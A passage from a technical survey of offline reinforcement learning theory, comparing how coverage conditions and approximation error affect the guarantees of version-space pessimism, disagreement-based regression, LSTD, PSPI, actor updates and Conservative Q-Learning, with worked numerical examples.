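The faster bound also has large constants. For a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength α, the multiplier on √D is 3(1 + 4H/α)(1 + H³/α), which is about 123,000 when H = 10 and α = 1. Liu and colleagues assume that F contains the exact Q* of the ordinary or regularised problem, so the multipliers in both results apply only to statistical error.

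### Stronger coverage with only Q*

Xie and Jiang's 2021 algorithm needs no weight functions and assumes only that F contains Q*. It compares value functions in a tournament. For each pair of functions, it groups the state-action pairs on which both are constant and regresses the Bellman backup on the groups. Each comparison therefore has its own regression class, which contains both functions. If one of them is Q*, the regression reproduces it exactly.

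As in the earlier example of pooled states, this grouping lets errors propagate through mixtures of transitions that no policy would produce. Push-forward coverage of next states limits their effect, provided the data also cover the starting states and every action in each state. C denotes the resulting bound on the density ratio.

Suppose the best function in F, h, is within ε_∞ of Q* at every pair. In any comparison, h differs from its own regressed backup by at most 2ε_∞. With unlimited data, the tournament winner therefore has an L2(μ) error of at most 2ε_∞ when it meets h. Under any distribution that the coverage condition allows, this error grows to at most 2√C ε_∞. Adding it up over future steps, and then over the decisions of the greedy policy, gives a loss of order

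√C ε_∞ / (1 − γ)²

The multiplier thus contains a coefficient even more demanding than uniform concentrability, and the error it multiplies is already measured in the sup norm. With γ = 0.9, C = 100 and ε_∞ = 0.01, the expression equals 10, the largest possible return.

### A class of transition models

A learner can also model the transitions. Uehara and Sun (2021) keep a set of transition models consistent with the data and choose the policy with the best worst-case value over this set. According to Liu and colleagues, Uehara and Sun's result shows that the data only need to cover the comparator policy when the model class contains the true model. A model determines the value of every policy, so the learner can apply pessimism to each policy separately.

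Zhan and colleagues point out that model classes do not avoid completeness, because a class that contains the true model implies a version of it. Let F contain the Q-function of every policy in Π under every model in the class, and let the helper class contain the backup of each such function under every model. The helper class then contains the true backup of every function in F. The logarithm of its size is only about 2 log |M| + log |Π|, where |M| is the number of models.

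In the example with hidden groups, the class M of transition models must include every division of the intermediate states, as the enlarged class of Q-functions did. This makes |M| so large that the usual statistical bound again requires a number of records proportional to the size of the groups.

The effect of a wrong model follows from the telescoping identity. If the rewards are known and Q_M is the Q-function of policy π under model M, then the Bellman error of Q_M in the true process is γ times the difference between the expected next values under M and under the true transitions. This difference is at most V_max times the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

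Suppose the version space contains a model whose total variation distance has a root-mean-square size of ε_M under μ, and no model in it has an error above e. The argument for pessimism then gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ γ V_max ( √C_π e + √C_π̂ ε_M ) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor γV_max/(1 − γ) is 90. If e and ε_M are both 0.001, C_π is 1.01 and C_π̂ is 100, the bound is about 0.99. The learned policy's term contributes 0.9, because the model that is accurate on the data may be badly wrong on the state-action pairs that policy visits. If some model in the version space is within 0.001 of the truth at every state-action pair, √C_π̂ disappears from the second term and the bound falls to about 0.18.

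Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit transition models, may not find a model with a small ε_M. A model has zero likelihood if it rules out even one observed transition. A model that is almost exact but omits a very rare transition can therefore have a lower likelihood than one with a much larger total variation error.

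## Must approximation error be multiplied by coverage at all?

The approximation error ε does not have to be multiplied by coverage if it is measured in the sup norm and the density ratio is finite. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that in this case the multiplier comes from least-squares regression, and that a different regression method removes it. The multiplier remains if ε is measured only in L2(μ), or if the data cover the features of a policy's actions but not the actions themselves.

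### How least squares concentrates its errors

Consider ordinary regression with records (x, y) from a training distribution μ. A test distribution ν has the same true regression function f* and a density ratio ν/μ of at most C, but the learner knows nothing else about ν. Suppose the class F contains a function h within ε_∞ of f* at every point. The squared test error of h is then at most ε_∞², whatever ν is. For least squares, however, the usual bound on the squared test error is of order

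C ε_∞² + C log(|F|/δ)/n

The multiplier is C here, not √C, because the error is squared.

Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can be this bad even with unlimited data. To see their construction with C = 100 and ε_∞ = 0.05, let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let each label be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so f* is 0.5 everywhere. The test distribution is uniform on the lowest 1% of the interval. The class contains two functions:

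| Function | Error on the lowest 1% | Error elsewhere | Squared training error | Squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| f | 0.49 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.2401 |

Least squares chooses f because its training error is slightly smaller. As f's error on the lowest 1% approaches 0.5, its squared test error approaches 0.25, which equals Cε_∞².

Some standard alternatives also fail. Averaging the two functions helps only partly. If f's error is 0.5, the mixture with the smallest training error weights them equally and has a squared test error of about 0.076, or 30 times that of h. Minimising the largest residual instead of the average can fail when labels are noisy. If labels are 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the largest residual is 0.5 for the constant 0.5 but 0.75 for the correct constant 0.25. Reweighting the records by ν/μ would work, but it requires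 knowing ν, which is an unknown occupancy in offline reinforcement learning.

### Disagreement-based regression

In the example, f beats h because many small gains on 99% of the data outweigh a large loss on the other 1%. Amortila and colleagues propose a method, disagreement-based regression, that ignores these small gains:

1. Choose a threshold τ of at least 3ε_∞.
2. For each pair of functions f and g in F, keep only the records where f(x) and g(x) differ by at least τ.
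3. Add up (f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² over those records and divide by n, the size of the whole dataset.
4. Give f a score equal to the largest such value over all g in F, and return the function with the lowest score.

If W_{f,g}(x) is 1 for the records that step 2 keeps and 0 for the others, the method returns

f̂ = the function in F that minimises the maximum over g in F of the average of W_{f,g}(x) · [ (f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² ]

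The maximum over g is needed because h is unknown to the learner. Subtracting g's loss removes the label noise, which would otherwise distort the scores because each pair of functions is evaluated on different records.

In the example, f and h differ by 0.44 on the lowest 1% of the interval and by 0.05 elsewhere, so the filter, with τ = 0.15, keeps only the lowest 1%. There, f's squared error exceeds h's by 0.2376. With unlimited data, f scores about 0.0024 and h scores 0, so the method returns h.

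The general argument depends on a non-negativity lemma. Let L(f; g) be the average above with unlimited data. Wherever f and h differ by at least τ, f is at least τ − ε_∞ away from f*, while h is at most ε_∞ away. If τ is at least 2ε_∞, it follows that

L(f; h) ≥ [ (τ − ε_∞)² − ε_∞² ] · Pr(|f − h| ≥ τ) = (τ² − 2τε_∞) · Pr(|f − h| ≥ τ) ≥ 0

Therefore, no function can do better than h on the records the filter keeps. Swapping f and g changes the sign of L, so L(h; g) is never positive and h scores 0. The chosen function f̂ must also score 0, so L(f̂; h) ≤ 0. At τ = 3ε_∞ the lemma gives L(f̂; h) ≥ 3ε_∞² · Pr(|f̂ − h| ≥ τ), so this probability is zero. Wherever there are data, f̂ is within 3ε_∞ of h and within 4ε_∞ of the truth. A finite density ratio ensures that test points also lie in this region, so the squared test error is at most 16ε_∞².

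With n records, f̂ can have larger errors on a small part of the data. Amortila and colleagues show that the variance of each filtered loss difference is at most 12 times its mean, which makes the statistical error shrink like 1/n. They obtain

squared test error ≤ 17ε_∞² + O( C log(|F|/δ)/n )

The constant rises from 16 to 17 because their bound on the large errors first subtracts ε_∞² from each squared error.

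In the example, 17ε_∞² is 0.0425, compared with 0.24 for least squares. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the statistical term falls to the same size after about 550,000 records. The density ratio must still be finite and still determines how much data the learner needs, but it no longer multiplies the approximation error.

Setting τ = 2ε_∞ reduces the constant to 10, but the statistical term then shrinks only like 1/√n. If ε_∞ is unknown, the learner can recover essentially the same guarantee by trying thresholds that double in size and choosing the smallest one for which a single function has a near-minimal score at that threshold and every larger one. Computation is the harder problem. Amortila and colleagues write that their method does not appear to be tractable, because the filter makes the objective non-smooth and non-convex.

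The method also works in the earlier two-action problem where least squares lost 0.5. The true rewards of a1 and a2 are 0.5 and 0, and the class contains f = (0.5, 0.6) and g = (0.4, 0). With τ = 0.3, the filter drops a1, where the functions differ by 0.1, and keeps a2, where they differ by 0.6. The learner then chooses g and takes a1, so it loses nothing, without pessimism.

### The offline reinforcement learning theorem

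To apply the method to problems with many steps, Amortila and colleagues add the filter to the minimax algorithm. Let y_f be the reward plus γ times the highest value of f at the next state. The algorithm returns the greedy policy of

f̂ = the function in F that minimises the maximum over g in F of the average of W_{f,g}(s, a) · [ (f(s, a) − y_f)² − (g(s, a) − y_f)² ]

The theorem assumes that some function in F has a Bellman error of at most ε_∞ at every state-action pair, and that for every f in F, some function in F is within ε_∞ of T f at every pair. It also assumes a finite uniform coefficient C_all. For functions and labels with absolute values of at most 1, the loss relative to the optimal policy is then at most of order

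ε_∞/(1 − γ) + √( C_all log(|F|/δ)/n ) / (1 − γ)

The proof bounds the average Bellman error of f̂ under any covered distribution. The nearest function in the class to T f̂ may differ from T f̂ by up to ε_∞, and f̂ may differ from that function by up to 3ε_∞ on records the filter discards. Larger differences contribute only to the statistical term. The approximation error is therefore at most ε_∞ + 3ε_∞ = 4ε_∞, and applying this bound to the occupancies of both the optimal policy and the learned policy gives a misspecification term of 8ε_∞/(1 − γ).

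Under the same assumptions, the bound for the ordinary minimax algorithm has a misspecification term of 4√(2C_all) ε_∞/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, C_all = 100 and ε_∞ = 0.01, this term is about 5.7, compared with 0.8 for the filtered version. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 10.

The statistical term still contains C_all because Amortila and colleagues do not combine their regression with pessimism, but the version-space argument extends to their regression. The extension assumes that for each policy π in Π, some function h_π in F has a sup-norm Bellman error of at most ε_∞ under T^π, and that for every f in F, F contains a function within ε_∞ of T^π f. The filtered scores use labels based on π's next action, and the version space of π contains every function that scores 0 with unlimited data.

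By the non-negativity lemma, each version space contains h_π, and every function in it has a Bellman error below 4ε_∞ wherever there are data. If C_π is finite, the comparator's lower estimate is therefore too low by at most 4ε_∞/(1 − γ). The learned policy's lower estimate is too high by at most ε_∞/(1 − γ), because its version space contains a function that is accurate at every pair. The pessimistic choice then gives

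J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 5ε_∞/(1 − γ)

Only the comparator needs coverage here, and the size of its coverage coefficient doesn't affect the approximation error. With finite data, the same concentration argument should add a term of order V_max √(C_π log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)/(1 − γ). Neither Amortila and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues state this combined bound, but later work may have proved a version of it.

### Why an L2(μ) error is still multiplied

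Disagreement-based regression needs some function in the class to be accurate everywhere, because comparisons with that function reveal large errors in the others. Removing h from the regression example leaves only f in the class, and f scores 0 because there is nothing to compare it with. Version-space pessimism also failed on a class with one function in the earlier example.

For the same reason, Amortila and colleagues note that a loss of order √C_all · ε is unavoidable in offline reinforcement learning if ε is an L2(μ) error. The earlier one-step penalty based on density ratios can replace C_all with the comparator's coefficient C_π, but its bound still multiplies ε by √C_π.

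### When the data cover only feature directions

For misspecified classes, Amortila and colleagues define the Bellman transfer coefficient by comparing f with the best approximation of T f in F, instead of with T f itself. In a linear class, the difference between f and this approximation is also linear, so the coefficient measures how well the data cover the feature directions that the policy visits.

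They write that a loss of order ε_∞ √C_transfer is unavoidable when only this coefficient is finite, where C_transfer is its largest value over all policies. They do not prove this for offline data, but cite lower bounds for learners that can choose their own actions. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves one of these bounds for problems with H steps in which linear functions of d features approximate the Q-function of every policy. If the sup-norm error is of order √(H/d), finding a near-optimal policy can require a number of trajectories exponential in H, even if everything is deterministic and the learner knows all the transitions. With H = 20 and d = 200,000, √(H/d) is only 0.01, while total rewards can be as large as 1.

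*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapts the argument to one step, using the fact that d-dimensional space contains far more than d nearly orthogonal directions. For example, 11,053 features are enough to give each of a million actions a feature vector of length 1, with the inner product of any two at most 0.1 in absolute value. Suppose one action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. A linear predictor with that action's feature vector as its weights predicts its reward exactly and every other reward to within 0.1, so the sup-norm error is at most 0.1. But trying an unrewarded action rules out only that action, so finding the rewarded one takes about 500,000 tries on average.

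The same example gives a lower bound for offline data. By a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem on experimental design, there is a data distribution μ on fewer than 100,000 of these actions such that, for every linear function g and every action a,

g(a)² ≤ 2d · E_μ[g²]

The transfer coefficient is then at most 2d, or 22,106, for every policy. If the data don't include the winning action, every recorded reward is zero, and no algorithm can do better than guess among the more than 900,000 remaining actions. The loss is then almost 1, or ten times ε_∞, however many records there are. For k actions, the construction gives a loss of at least about ε_∞ √(C_transfer/(16 log k)), which matches the claimed rate except for the logarithm.

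This doesn't contradict the guarantee for disagreement-based regression, because the density ratio is infinite at the missing actions. If the data instead contained all million actions equally often, the ratio would be at most a million. With unlimited data, the filtered regression would then be within 0.4 of the true reward at every action, which is close enough to identify the best one. But the guarantee would require a number of records proportional to this bound of a million. So when the density ratio is finite, poor coverage increases the amount of data needed, but when only the transfer coefficient is finite, poor coverage also leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

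The square root of d is also achievable. Lattimore and colleagues show that least squares on at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions leads to a loss of at most about 2ε_∞(1 + √(2d)). A learner that requires a loss below some δ > ε_∞ may need at least

½ exp( (d − 1)(ε_∞/δ)²/8 )

tries, which is exponential in d when δ is a fixed multiple of ε_∞. Du and colleagues report that Van Roy and Dong (2019) also extended the lower bound to one-step problems and proved an upper bound with matching dependence on d. When a simulator is available and linear functions approximate the Q-functions of all policies, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a loss of order √d ε_∞/(1 − γ)².

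Approximation error is not amplified in this way in ordinary prediction, where test points come from the same distribution as the data. Lattimore and colleagues give a squared error of order d/n + ε_∞² for that case. The dimension multiplies the approximation error only because the learner must choose an action and may pick one where the linear fit is poor.

### Exact factors in linear policy evaluation

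We have a more precise answer for estimating the value function of one fixed policy. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) study the ratio of the learner's error, given unlimited data, to the error of the best linear function. They call this ratio the approximation factor. They define approximation error as the distance from the true value function to the linear class, and do not assume Bellman completeness. In ordinary regression, least squares achieves a factor of 1 in the L2(μ) norm.

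Their main algorithm, least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), chooses weights θ that make the average product of the features and the temporal-difference error zero. This means solving Aθ = b, where

A = E[ φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s'))ᵀ ] and b = E[ φ(s) r ]

Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data, P the operator that averages a function over next states, and Π_μ the projection onto linear functions in L2(μ). LSTD's approximation factor in the L2(μ) norm is at most

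√( 1 + (γ p/σ)² )

where p is the most that Π_μP can enlarge a function in L2(μ), and σ is the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2) A Σ^(−1/2). In a table, p is large or infinite when states in the data lead to states that are rare or missing. A small σ means that the equations for θ are close to having no unique solution.

Suppose the data contain only state 1, which leads to an unseen state 2 whose reward is unknown. One nonzero feature can represent the value of state 1 exactly, so the smallest L2(μ) error is zero. But that value depends on the unknown reward, so no algorithm can guarantee a finite factor. In this example p is infinite, but Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári also construct problems with finite p and zero σ in which no algorithm can guarantee a finite factor.

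The table gives the best possible factors. The expressions with p, σ or A hold up to constants in the parameter ranges where the factor is large. σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A.

| Data | What the learner observes | L2(μ) factor | Sup-norm factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May miss states | States, or only their features | √(1 + (γp/σ)²) | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_min(A) |
| Contain every state | Only the features | √(1 + (γp/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
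| Contain every state | The states themselves | 1 | 1 |

The sup-norm factor does not include p because a small sup-norm error limits the error at every state, including those missing from the data. If the data contain every state but the learner observes only features, it can treat states with the same features as one state and solve the smaller process. This achieves the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9, but requires enough data to estimate transitions between the distinct feature vectors. A learner that observes the states can recover the value function exactly and then return its best linear approximation, but the number of records it needs grows with the number of states.

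LSTD can multiply approximation error by a large factor even when coverage is good. In one example, state 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and the single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The discount factor γ is 0.9, 34% of the records come from state 1, and the true values are 1 and 2.01. The best linear function is within 0.0034 of both values. LSTD returns about 1.22 and 2.44, so its largest error is more than 120 times that of the best linear function, although no density ratio exceeds 3. The error is this large because LSTD divides by A, which is only −0.008 here.

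The linear class in this example is far from Bellman complete. The Bellman backup of the zero function equals the rewards, −0.809 and 0.201, and no linear function is within 0.6 of both. The approximation error in the theorem for disagreement-based regression would therefore be at least 0.6, even though a linear function fits the true values almost perfectly.

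## What do computable pessimistic algorithms give up?

The version-space algorithm searches over every policy, which is impractical for large policy classes. Xie and colleagues also propose an algorithm that replaces this search with a series of simpler optimisation problems. Its guarantee still depends on how well the data cover the comparator, but the algorithm needs far more data and is more sensitive to small approximation errors.

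### The cost of the exact search

The exact search has to compute a separate lower estimate L(π) for every policy. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies. The statistical bound contains only the logarithm of this number, about 69, but a direct search would have to solve about 10³⁰ optimisation problems.

A local search that improves one policy in small steps can stop at a poor policy, because L(π) can jump when a small change in π pushes a function over the threshold and out of the version space.

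### Pessimistic soft policy iteration

The computable algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), alternates between a critic, which estimates the value of the current policy, and an actor, which improves the policy. It starts with the policy π₁ that chooses all actions with equal probability. In each round t = 1, …, T:

1. The critic finds f_t, the function in F that minimises J_f(π_t) + λ B_{π_t}(f).
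2. The actor sets π_{t+1}(a | s) proportional to π_t(a | s) · exp(η f_t(s, a)).

The output policy π̄ picks one of π₁, …, π_T at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

The weight λ replaces the threshold of the version space. A larger λ puts more weight on fitting the data and less on giving the policy a low value. The actor's step size is η. Because π_{t+1} depends only on the sum of the earlier critics' functions, the learner needs to compute the policy's action probabilities only in the states where it uses them.

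When F is linear, the critic minimises a quadratic function of the weights, which sometimes has a closed-form solution. For other classes, Xie and colleagues assume access to a procedure that solves the critic's problem, so their guarantee doesn't cover a neural network that gradient descent has only partly optimised.

The earlier two-action problem shows the effect of λ. Its true rewards are (0.5, 0), and the functions are f = (0.5, 0.6) and g = (0.4, 0). With unlimited data, B is 0 for f and 0.0063 for g. If the current policy takes a2 with probability p, the critic compares 0.5 + 0.1p for f with 0.4(1 − p) + 0.0063λ for g.

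If λ is below about 15.9, the critic always selects g, the actor moves towards a1, and the loss goes to zero. If λ is 40, the critic selects g when p is above 0.30 and f when p is below 0.30. With small steps, p settles near 0.30, and the output policy loses about 0.15. If λ is above about 95, the critic always selects f, and the algorithm eventually takes a2 and loses 0.5, as least squares did.

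### Why the statistical rate is slower

To analyse round t, Xie and colleagues keep the transitions but change the reward to R + f_t − T^{π_t} f_t. In this modified process, f_t is exactly the Q-function of π_t. Let J_t(π) be the value of a policy in the modified process. For any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π_t) = [ J(π) − J_t(π) ] + [ J_t(π) − J_t(π_t) ] + [ J_{f_t}(π_t) − J(π_t) ]

The left bracket comes from the change in reward. It equals the average of T^{π_t} f_t − f_t under the comparator's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ.

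The middle bracket is the actor's error. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) bounds its average over T rounds by V_max √(log|A|/(2T))/(1 − γ), for a suitable step size. The exponential update achieves this bound in every state separately, so the learner doesn't need to know which states the comparator visits. With ten actions, it takes about 11,500 rounds to reduce the bound to 0.01 V_max/(1 − γ).

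The right bracket is the critic's overestimate of its own policy. Let h_t be the best approximation to Q^{π_t} in F, and suppose that B_{π_t}(h_t) is at most τ. Since f_t minimises the critic's objective,

J_{f_t}(π_t) + λ B_{π_t}(f_t) ≤ J_{h_t}(π_t) + λτ

The value of h_t exceeds J(π_t) by at most ε_real/(1 − γ), so the overestimate is at most ε_real/(1 − γ) + λτ. The same inequality gives B_{π_t}(f_t) ≤ V_max/λ + τ. Raising λ therefore makes f_t fit the data better but weakens the guarantee of pessimism.

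Balancing λτ against √(V_max/λ)/(1 − γ) gives

λ = ( V_max / ((1 − γ)² τ²) )^(1/3)

which is the value in Theorem 4.1 of Xie and colleagues. Both terms then equal (V_max τ/(1 − γ)²)^(1/3). The statistical part of τ shrinks like 1/n, so this error shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

For general classes, the rate is slower still because the set of policies that PSPI can generate grows with the number of rounds, T. The logarithm of the set's size is of order T log|F|, so the statistical error is of order (T/n)^(1/3), while the actor's error is of order 1/√T. Choosing T of order n^(2/5) balances the two errors and gives a rate of n^(−1/5). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the version-space search. For linear classes, the complexity of the policy set grows at most logarithmically with T, and the rate is n^(−1/3).

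The slower rate is partly due to the penalty. If the critic instead minimised J_f(π_t) over the version space of π_t, the λτ term would disappear, and the same calculation would give rates of n^(−1/4) for general classes and n^(−1/2) for linear ones. But the critic would then have to solve a constrained problem in every round.

### A cube root in the misspecification term

Because τ includes 39 ε_real², the balance above also produces a cube root of ε_real². In unsquared errors, the misspecification part of Theorem 4.1 is of order

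√C [ ε/(1 − γ) + ( V_max ε_real²/(1 − γ)² )^(1/3) ]

where ε combines the realizability and completeness errors as before. The version-space bound has only the part with ε/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, C = 1.01, ε_real = 0.01 and no completeness error, that part is 0.10 and the cube-root part is 0.47, ignoring constants. Making ε_real a thousand times smaller reduces the cube-root part only a hundredfold.

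Corollary 5, which compares PSPI with the optimal policy under the same conditions, leaves out the cube-root term. The omission matters because that term is larger than ε_real/(1 − γ) by a factor of (R_max/ε_real)^(1/3). The corollary follows from the theorem as stated only when ε_real is zero, so the theorem's bound is safer for a misspecified class.

### Coverage for every policy the algorithm may generate

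In the version-space theorem, the transfer coefficient compares the Bellman errors of the comparator π, f − T^π f, under π's occupancy and the data distribution. The PSPI theorem uses the same comparison for f − T^{π_t} f, where π_t can be any policy the algorithm generates. The target distribution is still π's occupancy, so the data need not cover the generated policies. A finite density ratio C_π is enough for both theorems.

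The conditions can differ when the comparator visits state-action pairs that the data do not contain. Suppose one such pair gives no reward and leads to state y, where the comparator takes action b. If γ = 0.9 and every function in F assigns the missing pair 0.9 times its value for b in y, then no function has a Bellman error at that pair under the comparator. But if π_t takes c in y, the error is 0.9 times the difference between the function's values for b and c. The transfer coefficient can then be infinite for PSPI even if it is finite for the version-space search.

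F must also approximately contain the Q-function of every policy PSPI may generate and be approximately complete under each policy's evaluation operator. The maximum in the definition of ε_real ranges over the occupancies of all these policies and the comparator. If F is misspecified, ε_real may therefore be larger than it would be for a small, fixed policy class.

### Choosing a threshold when the error is unknown

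PSPI needs a value for the unknown ε_real to set λ, just as the version-space search needs one to set τ. A value that is too large can also do harm. To see this in the two-action example, add a third function, (0, 0.3), which is badly wrong about a1 and has B = 0.2448. If the learner can choose randomised policies, the version-space algorithm has three possible results:

| Threshold τ | Functions kept | Probability of a2 | Loss |
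|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0063 | f | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.0063 to just below 0.2448 | f and g | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2448 or more | f, g and (0, 0.3) | 0.57 | 0.29 |

A threshold that is too large admits a function that gives a1 no value, so the algorithm splits its choices between the two actions. The theorem's threshold of 0.39 therefore causes a loss of 0.29, even with the correct value of ε_real.

If the learner assumes an ε_real that is k times too large, the coverage-dependent part of the general version-space bound grows by at most a factor of k. If the assumed value is too small, the version space may exclude every good approximation to a policy's value, and the theorem no longer applies.

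PSPI never excludes a function completely, so an underestimate weakens its bound more gradually. If the assumed ε_real is ten times too small, τ is a hundred times too small, and the bound on the overestimate, λτ, grows by a factor of about 22. But a learner that assumes no misspecification keeps increasing λ as data accumulate. If the logarithm in the threshold formula is 10, λ passes 15.9 at about 88,000 records and 95 at about 1.3 million. In the two-action example without the third function, PSPI loses nothing apart from statistical and optimisation error with fewer than 88,000 records, but it always takes a2 with more than 1.3 million.

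Xie and colleagues leave model selection to future work, but model selection can't solve this problem in general. Suppose the data contain only a1, with a reward of 0.5, and the class again contains only f and g. If a2 has a reward of 0.6, f is exactly right and a threshold of zero is valid. If a2 has a reward of zero, the version space must include g, which requires a threshold of at least 0.01. The datasets are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only the data can determine which threshold is needed. Running the algorithm with several thresholds doesn't help either, because the learner must compare the resulting policies using the same data.

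### Policies with their own parameters

In PSPI, the critic's functions determine the policy completely. Practical actor-critic methods usually give the policy its own parameters, often in a separate neural network, and many use continuous actions, for which log|A| is infinite. Li and colleagues address both differences.

For continuous actions, log|A| is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the comparator to the starting policy, averaged over the states the comparator visits. This divergence can be finite for standard continuous policies, such as Gaussian ones.

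Separate policy parameters cause a harder problem. Li and colleagues prove that a natural approach, choosing the parameters that maximise the average of PSPI's objective over the states in the data, can fail even with a finite density ratio, an accurate critic and unlimited data. In their example, the actor's error is at least 1/2 in every round after the first.

The difficulty is that gains in some states can hide losses in others. Consider a one-step problem with states x and y, in which the policy must use the same action probabilities in both states. Action 1 pays 0 in x and 1 in y, and action 2 does the reverse. If x makes up 90% of the states in the data but only 10% of the states the comparator visits, the average over the data favours action 2. In the comparator's states, action 1 is better by 0.8 on average. (Here the policy class is also too restrictive to follow the critic in each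 state, but the failure that Li and colleagues prove doesn't depend on this.)

One alternative is to change the policy parameters θ by a step η v_k in round k. The vector v_k is chosen so that v_k · ∇ log π_k(a | s) approximates the advantage f_k(s, a) − f_k(s, π_k), which is the critic's value for an action minus its average value under the policy. The least-squares update, LSPU, finds v_k by regression on the data. Squared errors can't cancel between states, so the change of measure applies.

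Let ε_actor be the largest L2(μ) error of the best such approximation in any round. (Li and colleagues define theirs as a squared error.) With many rounds and unlimited data, the actor contributes at most an amount of order

√C ε_actor / (1 − γ)

to the loss, where C bounds the comparator's density ratio. Misspecification amplification can thus occur in the actor as well as in the critic. With C = 100, ε_actor = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the expression is 1. If the policy gradients can represent the advantage exactly, both this term and the actor's statistical error disappear.

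Li and colleagues also propose a distributionally robust update, DRPU, which controls an average error without squaring it. It minimises the largest weighted error over all weightings of the data with average weight 1 and maximum weight C. This largest error is the worst average error over a fraction 1/C of the data. If an update has an error of 1 on 1% of the data and zero elsewhere, its root-mean-square error is 0.1. With C = 4, the least-squares bound is √4 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the worst average over a quarter of the data is 0.04. With C = 100, both are 1.

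DRPU requires a reasonably accurate value of C. If the data come from the comparator, all the weights can be 1, and DRPU reduces to behaviour cloning. In a small simulation of this case, DRPU converged to the comparator, while LSPU levelled off at a worse policy.

The critic's approximation error remains in these results. Li and colleagues assume that the critic overestimates its policy's value by at most ε_o/(1 − γ) and that its average underestimate T^{π_k} f_k − f_k under the comparator's occupancy is at most ε_b. The total loss then includes (ε_o + ε_b)/(1 − γ). Li and colleagues note that earlier work, including the 2022 paper by Cheng and colleagues on adversarially trained actor-critic methods, achieves both error bounds under standard assumptions.

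For a misspecified class, ε_o can depend on how well the data cover the generated policies, as in the earlier example with the single function (0.5, 1), so the assumption about the critic includes the same requirement as the definition of ε_real.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used method, avoids both the policy search and the version space. Liu and colleagues give what they describe as the first sample-size guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular setting. They study undiscounted problems with H steps and penalize the reward by α times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy.

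Let f(s) be the highest regularised value that f allows in state s, and let T̂f be the function in a helper class G that best fits the backup of f. Their version of CQL minimises the average over the data of

f(s) − f(s, a) + λ ( f(s, a) − (T̂f)(s, a) )²

It then returns the policy that attains f(s) in each state. The difference f(s) − f(s, a) is large when f rates other actions above those in the data.

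This penalty also lowers the estimated value at the start of the episode. If μ is the occupancy of a behaviour policy, values at successive steps cancel, and

H E_μ[ f(s) − f(s, a) ] = f(s₁) − (behaviour policy's expected reward) − H E_μ[ f − T f ]

The behaviour policy's reward does not depend on f, so among functions with a small Bellman error on the data, CQL favours those with a low starting value f(s₁). The cancellation requires data whose distribution at each step follows from the previous step, which is a condition of Theorem 23 of Liu and colleagues.

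The theorem also assumes that F contains the exact regularised Q* and that G contains the backup of every function in F. It bounds the loss in regularised reward by an amount of order

(H⁴/α²) · [ λ H² log(|F||G|/δ)/n + H C_{π*}/λ ]

The only coverage term in the bound is the optimal policy's coefficient, C_{π*}. With the best λ, which is proportional to √(C_{π*} n), the bound is of order (H^5.5/α²) √(C_{π*} log(|F||G|/δ)/n). If the learner doesn't know C_{π*} and leaves it out of λ, the factor 2√C_{π*} becomes 1 + C_{π*}. When C_{π*} is 100, the factor increases from 20 to 101.

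The n^(−1/2) rate is much faster than PSPI's, but the factors multiplying it are large. With H = 10, α = 1, C_{π*} = 1 and a logarithmic term of 30, the bound falls to 1 only at about three trillion records, ignoring numerical constants. Regularisation is also essential, because the lower bound with hidden groups rules out a general guarantee without it under the same coverage and completeness assumptions.

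The theorem has no term for approximation error. If we replace Q* in the proof with the best function in a misspecified class, the bracket appears to gain a term of order λε², where ε combines the L2(μ) Bellman error and the completeness error. If λ still grows like √n, so does this term. Fixing λ near √C_{π*}/ε would keep the combined effect at order √C_{π*} ε, ignoring H and α, but would again require knowing ε. The bound would also have to include any overestimate of the optimal starting value, which can be large even when the L2(μ) error is small.

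The guarantees differ as follows. C always refers to the comparator, which is the optimal policy for CQL.

| Algorithm | Coverage condition | Statistical rate | Effect of approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-space search | Transfer coefficient for the comparator's Bellman errors | n^(−1/2) | √C ε/(1 − γ) |
| PSPI, general class | Transfer coefficients for every generated policy's Bellman errors | n^(−1/5) | The same, plus a term of order √C ε_real^(2/3) |
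| PSPI, linear class | As above | n^(−1/3) | Assumed to be zero |
| LSPU, actor only | Density ratio | n^(−1/2) | √C ε_actor/(1 − γ), plus the critic's error |
| DRPU, actor only | Density ratio, with C known | n^(−1/2) | Worst weighted actor error, plus the critic's error |
| CQL, regularised reward | Density ratio, with data from consistent steps | n^(−1/2) with the best λ | Assumed to be zero |

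### Experiments that vary the data

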